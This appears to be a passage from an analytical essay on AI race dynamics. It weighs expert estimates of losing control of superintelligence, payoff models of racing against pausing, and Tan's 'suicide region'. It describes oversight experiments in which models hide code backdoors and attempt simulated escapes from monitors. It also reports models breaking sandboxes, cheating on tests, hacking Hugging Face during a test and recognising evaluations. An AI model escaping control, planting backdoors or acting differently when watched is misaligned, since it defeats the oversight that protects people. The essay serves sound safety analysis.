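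The lack of a plan or a guarantee shows that nobody can be confident q is low, but it doesn't show that q is high. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* considers the risk of current plans unacceptable, but argues that listing ways they could go wrong does not establish a probability of takeover above 50%. To get from "we have no guarantee" to "we will probably lose control", Tegmark needs Turing's assumption that a more capable machine ends up in charge unless something prevents it.

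### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues tried to make the probability measurable. They call the chance that superintelligence escapes control the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first atomic test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000.

Their experiments concern scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Each experiment is a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. The researchers had language models play four games:

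- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and voting.
- In Debate, a judge hears two debaters argue opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

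The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then measured how skill at each game changed with general ability, and the results varied by game. In Wargames, greater ability helped the monitors but not the escapees. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked rather than because they hid them better.

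Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers used oversight in a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Adding steps narrows the gap between the models at each step but creates more chances to fail, and the best number of steps depends on the game.

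With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates were lower for larger gaps.

These rates are not estimates of q. The Houdinis were ordinary models that the researchers had instructed to misbehave, and writing a clever escape plan for a narrator is much easier than escaping. The calculation also treats each step as independent, but one undetected failure could corrupt every later check. Engels and colleagues say their method could estimate the Compton constant if applied to more realistic settings. They add that experts currently disagree about the constant's value.

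In May 2025 the Guardian, in an article archived as News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, reported that Tegmark had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rates in three of the four games, but the published paper contains no derivation of it. Tegmark wants the companies to do the calculation themselves, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* quotes him as telling them that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

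Engels and colleagues also point out that a low Compton constant might not be enough to keep superintelligence under control. If each new generation brought a separate 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half by the seventh generation. The model's q covers only the first superintelligence, so it understates the risk if the winner has to build more.

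### What individual experts have said

The highest estimates come from people who think current methods cannot work at all. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence, which is the conditional form the argument requires. They give no exact percentage, but they leave very little room for survival. A commenter defending the position statement by MIRI, the institute where both work, similarly describes its thesis as a prediction of "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Scribner also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, who has put the probability of doom at 99.99%.

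Christiano's three-year estimate is lower, but its condition is close to the right one. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Wells (2026) describes in *Driverless*, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. This is nearly the same as loss of control. He hopes the real figure is lower because governments may intervene, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with intervention.

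Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are evidence about how soon superintelligence may arrive. An earlier arrival would affect q only indirectly, by leaving less time for alignment.

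*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Hubinger's September 2026 estimate for a different event, that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He put the chance above 10%, although he considers the risk from existing models low. His q is probably well above 10%, because his estimate counts only extinction and allows for the possibility that superintelligence takes longer than a decade.

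Estimates from other prominent figures cluster between 10% and 25%. Engels and colleagues attribute a 2023 estimate of 10–20% to Amodei, while Scribner gives Amodei's range as 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome". That phrase could include misuse as well as loss of control.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. Scribner puts Musk's p(doom) at around 20%. According to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz said in September that Musk had told him AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. Later that month, Musk told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90% likely and a bad one 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

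Geoffrey Hinton's estimates have changed more. MIRI quotes him as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%". By August 2026 his estimate was 10–20%, and he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that experts should stop giving these numbers because the public mistakes them for expert estimates. His example is the 10% given by the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, he notes, and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the figures are not measurements, and the difference between 15% and 20% probably means very little. But governments still have to decide whether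 to race. A government that races, but would stop if it thought q was above 10%, has judged that q is no higher than that, even if it never states a number.

### Surveys of researchers

In the largest survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed AI research answered, Gizmodo reported. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Smith puts the average estimate at 15–20%, which is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

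The median also varied with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% for four versions of the question. The 10% came from the version closest to q, which asked about people's inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It is a little odd that this version had the highest median, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But the question also counted permanent loss of power, and different researchers answered different versions.

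BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* quotes the finding that 68.3% of respondents considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports one criticism of the survey, that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This criticism does not help estimate q, though it may be a good reason to spend money differently.

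A second criticism is that asking for the probability of an extreme event prompts people to think about it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the AI Impacts survey with a University College London survey that used open questions, in which only 3% of researchers raised apocalyptic worries. The two results are compatible, since a researcher could think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation when asked what worries them. Many experts may also never have considered one of the main arguments for a high q. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that an advanced system with almost any goal would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources.

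The AI Impacts answers are three years old, and AI has improved enormously since. More recent surveys cover smaller or more selected groups. Scribner reproduces a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that shows expert estimates for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, but that category is broader than loss of control. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who work on a danger full time have usually studied it more than others, but they also chose that work because they were already worried.

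### Why the risk might be lower

Many researchers who accept that alignment is unsolved expect to solve it on the way to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this view in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that current techniques would not scale to superhuman systems. But he thought researchers had been lucky in how deep learning developed, still had many easy improvements to make, and would muddle through. Developers would first align systems somewhat better than humans, then use them to help align the next ones.

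A comment on the steam-engine post explains how this could work even if the first system is flawed. The system might want to be aligned, understand the problem as well as its makers do, and treat its remaining faults as bad habits to break. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next instead of growing.

Researchers can already practise some of this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can study them as biologists study fruit flies. Because the researchers know what is wrong with these models, they can test treatments and measure whether they work.

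Yudkowsky and Soares think that practice on weaker AIs will not carry over to an AI capable of taking over. Developers can learn from any number of failures while an AI is too weak to take over or resist correction. Once an attempt to take over would succeed, they have to be right the first time, because the AI must never try. Christiano also expects AI to help with alignment, but he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason.

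Another hope is that a laboratory could build a superintelligence in isolation, test it thoroughly and release it only if it passed. Amodei's view that the outcome depends on developers' care is consistent with this hope, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. If testing in isolation worked, Ash would be wrong to assume that building an AGI is the same act as "firing" it.

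There is already evidence against relying on isolation. Maxwell reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in an isolated environment. That model was far from superintelligent. Christiano argues that people might be unable to control even a superintelligence trained entirely inside a data centre.

He also worries about theft. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a careful laboratory held back a dangerous model for a year of testing, a less careful rival could steal it and skip the tests.

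Some people doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to worry about. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) compared essays by leading figures in the field and found that Mark Zuckerberg's main concern was concentrated power, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered talk of doom harmful in itself. LeCun has also said that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. Their view is a reason to doubt that anyone will finish the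 race soon, so it lowers p(doom) more than q, which is conditional on superintelligence.

### Evidence from the newest models

Recent tests show that developers can reduce the misbehaviour they measure. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The security company Gray Swan found in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs. Other companies' models cheated much more often, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. In a race, the risk depends more on the winner's care than on the average developer's, and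 nobody knows who will win.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested may behave differently otherwise.

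The good results would therefore be more reassuring if monitoring were improving as well. According to Maxwell, Anthropic's August 2026 safety report still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does research autonomously as low, but with less confidence than before. None of this measures q directly. Scribner notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems could not make humanity lose control, so even a perfectly behaved model has not yet been in a position to do so.

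### The estimates against the 10% threshold

In the worked example, where disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a nation whose rival has paused should pause too if q is above 10%. The table compares each estimate with that threshold. Only some of the estimates assume that someone builds superintelligence, and none exactly describes a race between two nations.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Event | Estimate | Against 10% |
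|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques | Near certainty | Far above |
| Tegmark | May 2025 | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat | 90% | Far above |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% | Well above |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | Above |
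| Amodei | Reported September 2026 | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% | At or above |
| Hinton | August 2026 | Doom, undefined | 10–20% | At or above |
| Musk | September 2026 | Destruction of humanity, or a bad outcome | 10–20% | At or above |
| Median researcher, asked about control | 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | At the threshold |
| Median researcher, other wordings | 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad | 5% | Below |
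| LeCun | Reported September 2026 | Doom, undefined | No figure; much less likely than nuclear holocaust | Probably below |

The figures from Amodei, Hinton and Musk are the hardest to interpret, because excluding misuse would lower them, while assuming that superintelligence arrives, and arrives in a race, would raise them. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%. If he is right, the odds are high enough for a joint pause to pass the test in the example, but nobody should be confident enough of disaster to say that pausing is best even when the rival races.

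A researcher who accepts the 5% median could still favour a joint pause, but only if they think disaster is worse than the example assumes. At q = 5%, racing against a rival who has paused is worse than pausing too only if disaster is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good.

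## How losing control compares with losing to a rival

Two people can agree on q and still disagree about whether to race if they value the outcomes differently. The running example sets victory at 1, defeat at 1 and disaster at 9, but these numbers are illustrative. Some people think defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction, and a few would not count the end of humanity as a loss.

### How bad defeat would be

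Advocates of racing mostly fear permanent authoritarian rule. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the fear that an authoritarian state could use AI to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control. They quote Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology.

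Tegmark argues that alien minds would be worse masters than Chinese ones. The range of possible minds is vast, so a superintelligence that people stumble into would probably lack anything like human consciousness, compassion or morality. He imagines one that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding. Even a cruel government would have reason not to do this, because its members need to breathe. He thinks people would more likely die as a side effect that nobody could predict.

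Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, although their own payoffs leave this out. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* goes further and expects that most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long term. In the short term, however, their political enemies might fare worst. Those enemies would include the leaders of the losing country, so the people who decide whether to race may lose more from defeat than the citizens they represent.

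Someone could still believe that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, which would raise L from 1 to 9, equal to D. If q is 30%, a nation then gains 3.5 in expected payoff by racing when its rival does, compared with 0.7 before. But a joint race also leaves each side 5.5 worse off than a mutual pause, up from 2.7, because each has a 35% chance of ending up under the other's rule. People who dread defeat therefore have more reason to race if their rival does, and also more reason to want a pause that both sides keep.

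### Tyranny requires someone in control

A government can use superintelligence to rule forever only if the superintelligence obeys it. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* expressed this as a formula:

P(lasting tyranny) = P(lasting tyranny, if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

The formula was a reply to another reader, who had noticed that people worried about AI takeover tend to think lasting authoritarianism is much less likely. That reader guessed that Amodei might put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervened, compared with 5–25% for doom.

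Suppose two people agree that tyranny would follow in 60% of the cases where humans keep control. If one puts the chance of losing control at 10%, her overall probability of tyranny is 54%, and tyranny looks like the main danger. If the other puts the chance of losing control at 90%, his overall probability of tyranny is only 6%. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about alignment, since they agree about what governments would do with an AI that obeyed them.

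By the same arithmetic, racing offers less protection against a rival's victory as q, the chance of losing control, rises. If a nation pauses while its rival races, the rival wins and keeps control with probability 1−q. Joining the race halves that probability. At q = 10%, racing cuts the chance of defeat from 90% to 45%, which is a strong reason to race for anyone who fears foreign rule. At q = 90%, it cuts the chance only from 10% to 5%.

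Tegmark told the first reader that even someone who thinks tyranny far more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He expected both countries to develop controllable tools instead and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons, so neither would try to conquer the other. He was describing a joint pause, and didn't say what a government that puts q at 10% should do about a rival who builds AGI anyway.

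Tyranny could also come from the winner's own side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a small group or even one person who gained control of an AGI might use it to take over the world. Citizens of the winning country would then live under tyranny despite having avoided foreign rule, and for them W might be well below what their leaders expect.

### How much the winner would gain

Advocates of racing usually assume that the first nation to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". On this view, AGI would automate most labour, and large groups of AGI systems would speed up research and production. The resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one.

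Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough for dominance. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which lets its owner dominate a rival one step behind. In their illustration, a nation at capability level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and building them takes factories as well as clever designs. An adversary with nuclear weapons would be especially hard to subdue.

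A long lead may also be hard to keep. If each advance takes more resources than the last, following is easier than leading. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. It would have an incentive to attack before the leader finished, so even a mistaken belief that AI will be decisive could cause a war.

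However, AI that improves itself could turn a lead of weeks into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and that a nation gains no advantage from an AI it can't control. This is true, but the two-nation model already counts that danger in q, so reducing W for the same reason would count it twice.

Their better reason for reducing W is that the dangers would continue after victory. A later system might be misaligned even if the first one was not, somebody might misuse the technology, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. A winner that had to guard against these dangers could not use its AI for whatever it wanted.

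A smaller prize lowers the threshold for a joint pause, W/(W+D). With D = 9, halving W from 1 to 0.5 reduces the threshold from 10% to about 5%, and halving it again reduces it to under 3%. Defeat would also be less bad, because a nation that could not be conquered might eventually catch up. If W and L both fall by half, a nation gains only half as much by racing when its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their doubts conclusive, and discount the expected benefit of racing only modestly. The doubts also partly weaken the case for a high q. If a nation with somewhat better AI could not overpower its rivals, a rogue AI that was only somewhat better than the others might also fail to. This objection applies less to Tegmark's fear when the system he has in mind is far more capable than every human and every other machine.

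In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that the prize for winning is overrated, because controllable AI could enrich both countries by a much greater factor than either could gain by taking over the rest of the planet. A country with a quarter of the world's output could at most quadruple its share through conquest, while new technology could multiply world output many times over. But governments that race out of fear for their security may not find a comparison of wealth persuasive.

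### How bad disaster would be

The threshold, q*, depends most on how bad disaster would be compared with how good victory would be. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, q* is 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

For most people, losing everyone they know would outweigh any national victory many times over. But a reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that W could equal or exceed D. Extinction would kill everyone alive, whereas the winner could spend the resources of the reachable universe on its own values. The same reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way.

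A few people would not count loss of control as a disaster. Tegmark calls them the "replacement" school because they expect smarter machines to replace humanity and regard that as the next stage of evolution. He quotes Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, who asked, "Why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" He also cites Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement for accelerating technology and says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

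Someone who thought replacement was as good as victory would set D at −W. Racing would then be worth W to them whether or not humans kept control, so the suicide-race argument would give them no reason to stop, however high q was. They would also have little reason to care which country finished first.

The pure version of this view seems rare. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* concluded from Verdon's writings that he expects either humans to survive or machines to carry on human values. If a successor has to share human values to be worth having, an alignment failure is still a disaster. Tegmark challenges the hope that machines would carry on those values by claiming that most possible minds would lack consciousness or compassion.

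Tegmark also predicts that replacement would lose a global referendum. A commenter replied that people might have voted against the agricultural and industrial revolutions too. The comparison horrified Tegmark, since neither revolution replaced every human being. He asked how anyone who believed in democracy could let a tiny minority kill everyone else against their will. The commenter said he did not support replacement either. He meant that a vote against a change doesn't prove that the change would be bad, but consent still matters if the people deciding are gambling with other people's lives.

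In September, Hendrycks (2026) brought this dispute to the AI companies in *Suicidal Compassion*, warning that utilitarians working there imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being it contains, no matter who enjoys it. If AIs can be happy, a universe full of them could contain far more happiness than the Earth, which makes W enormous.

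But a very large W does not by itself favour hurrying. R, the value of what comes after a joint pause, is nearly as large as W if the pause would eventually lead to the same cosmic future with less risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that someone who counts all future generations could accept very long delays to technology if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. A utilitarian has reason to race now only if the AIs would probably be happy even if humans lost control, or if the chance would not come again.

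### Cures for people now alive

A more widely shared reason to accept the risk is that everyone alive is going to die anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that humans controlled might cure most of what kills them.

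In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Medicine guided by superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If q is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1−q) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever q is below about 97%. In the two-nation model's terms, success adds 1,360 years and disaster takes away 40, so disaster is 1/34 as bad as success is good.

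The threshold is so high because superintelligence is assumed to add centuries to each life. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. The threshold would also fall, to about 44%, if people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, because distant years would then hardly count.

Bostrom compares launching now with never launching, but a temporary pause would only postpone the benefits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, roughly 8% of the people now alive. On the 1,400-year assumption, the average person would still live longer with the pause if it lowered q from 30% to below about 25%. Tegmark says he would accept waiting a couple of decades for beneficial AGI. At the same rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in that time, although he expects tool AI to prevent some of those deaths.

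When Bostrom adds safety progress to his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a race, a pause would be hardest at that point, because the leader would have to stop just before full deployment while its rival caught up.

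In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He adds in a forum post introducing the paper that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. One of them is the rivalry between nations. If the winner shared its cures, patients in the losing country would benefit too, so the deaths those cures could prevent would be a reason to build superintelligence soon but not to build it before China. They would be a reason to beat China only to the extent that the winner would keep the cures for itself.

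It is also unclear whether governments think about the race this way. The LessWrong post's author thinks most government decision-makers do not consider life extension, although the heads of AI companies may. One commenter expects officials to start thinking about living much longer around when they start taking extinction seriously, because both follow fairly obviously from superintelligence.

### Compton's choice

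The leaders of the American atomic bomb project faced a similar comparison between defeat and the end of humanity. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton.

Compton's reaction comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 feature in The American Weekly, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes at length. Buck quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reports that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

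Buck quotes the remark about the Nazis directly but paraphrases the limit, in an account published 17 years after the events. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) misstates the limit as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied there had ever been such a probability. When another scientist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen the calculations and was still worried when Buck spoke to him. Bethe (1946) had already described "much public discussion" of the question, so Buck's feature did not start the public debate.

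The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, thinks Bethe later made the worry sound sillier than it had been in 1945. Three of the project's physicists concluded in a 1946 report that burning air would always lose more energy than it could use to keep burning. But at one extreme temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the usable energy, which they found uncomfortably close. No bomb they were considering could have come near that temperature. Teller still asked another group to redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that group reached essentially the same conclusion.

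Even if Compton never gave an exact limit, the reported one shows how much worse he thought the end of mankind would be than Nazi rule. If stopping the project had meant certain Nazi victory, refusing any risk above three in a million would have meant treating the end of mankind as about 330,000 times as bad. If stopping had meant only a one-in-ten chance of Nazi victory, the ratio would still be about 33,000. The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is more than 16,000 times the reported limit.

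Compton's rule assumes that stopping would have removed the danger, which was true only if Germany did not build its own bomb. Germany had mostly given up by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. If ignition had been possible and Germany had continued, stopping would not have protected the Americans from either Nazi rule or the end of the world.

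## Why states may race even when they expect disaster

A government might race towards a likely disaster because it thinks defeat would be worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about this from a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials could reason the same way about AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

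But a government may race even if it thinks ruin is far worse than defeat. David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025, revised May 2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which both sides suffer the same disaster, whichever causes it. The paper is the strongest formal challenge to the hope that a shared danger will stop the race.

### Tan's model

Tan, a finance scholar at the American University of the Middle East in Kuwait, sees the United States and China speeding up their pursuit of AGI even though its outcome is highly uncertain, and finds this puzzling. When an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain, a firm usually does better to wait until it knows more. Even firms racing for the same patent may all hold back. The economist Helen Weeds compared such firms to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

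In his model, either of two states can deploy AGI at any time. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Four quantities matter:

- V is the value of the prize, which the leader wins if its AGI is safe.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
- D is the cost of disaster, which each state suffers in full if the AGI is unsafe.
- q is the probability that the AGI is unsafe.

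Tan writes about AGI rather than superintelligence, but he assumes that it will improve itself so quickly that the second state gets almost nothing.

Safety research lowers q over time as q = e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is how fast the research succeeds, so q halves at regular intervals. If the first year of research lowers q from 100% to 50%, the second lowers it to 25% and the third to 12.5%. A state that deploys early accepts more danger in exchange for a better chance of being first.

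The value of the prize drifts randomly, like a share price, but the main results do not depend on how it moves. Tan compares the two states' payoffs at a single moment near the end of the race. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Leader: (1−q)V − qD − I

Follower: −qD

### How the disaster cancels out

A state that expects its rival to deploy has to choose between leading and following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the gain from leading:

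(1−q)V − I

The disaster term, qD, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the difference between them, as it did in the two-nation model when the rival was certain to race. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/(1−q). This threshold can be called the pre-emption value, because above it a state would deploy to forestall its rival. Only the cost of deploying discourages the state from doing so, and that cost could be small because the state has probably spent most of the money by that stage.

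The leader may still expect a loss. Its payoff is above zero only if V is above the break-even value, (I+qD)/(1−q), which does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the pre-emption value and the break-even value the "suicide region". In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

The table shows both values for I = 1 and q = 50%, along with the payoffs for a prize of 5.

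| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption value | 2 | 2 |
| Break-even value | 12 | 102 |
| Size of the suicide region | 10 | 100 |
| Leader's payoff, if V = 5 | −3.5 | −48.5 |
| Follower's payoff, if V = 5 | −5 | −50 |
| Gain from leading, if V = 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the disaster is ten times as bad, the gain from leading is still 1.5, but the suicide region is ten times as large because the break-even value rises while the pre-emption value stays at 2. The region's size is the break-even value minus the pre-emption value, or qD/(1−q). Tan's revision subtracts them in the opposite order, which gives a negative number, but he is right that the region widens as D grows.

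More safety research narrows the region. If another year of research reduced q from 50% to 25%, the size at D = 10 would fall from 10 to about 3.3. The pre-emption value would also fall from 2 to about 1.3, because safer AGI is more tempting to deploy.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" and that states will race because they see guaranteed defeat as worse than a probable catastrophe. His model does not need that assumption. In its formulas, a state that follows a safe leader gets 0 and a state that suffers a disaster gets −D, so defeat is much better than disaster.

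If anything, the formulas understate the pressure the article describes, since a conquered state would presumably end up below 0. If its payoff is −L instead of 0, the pre-emption value falls by L. In the example, setting L = 1 lowers that value from 2 to 1 and expands the suicide region downwards.

### The saviour premium

Tan has so far assumed that the danger is the same whichever state deploys AGI. He then considers a state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. By deploying first, that state gains a chance at the prize and also prevents a deployment it considers more dangerous. This second benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium", equals D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of disaster, by that state's own estimate.

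Suppose that a state gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%. The more such a state fears disaster, the sooner it deploys. If D is 10, the premium is 10% of 10, or 1, which exactly offsets the loss from deploying. The pre-emption value falls to zero, so the state will deploy to win any prize, however small. If D is 100, it will deploy even for no prize, because it expects −51 from leading and −60 from following.

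The premium reverses when a state thinks its own AGI is less likely to be safe than its rival's, and shared ruin then does deter it. If the state gives its own AGI a 40% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, its pre-emption value is 5 when D is 10 and 27.5 when D is 100. But governments and companies seldom think of themselves as the careless ones, and if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both will hurry. Tan's examples of saviours include Amodei, who wants to stay at the frontier partly to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors.

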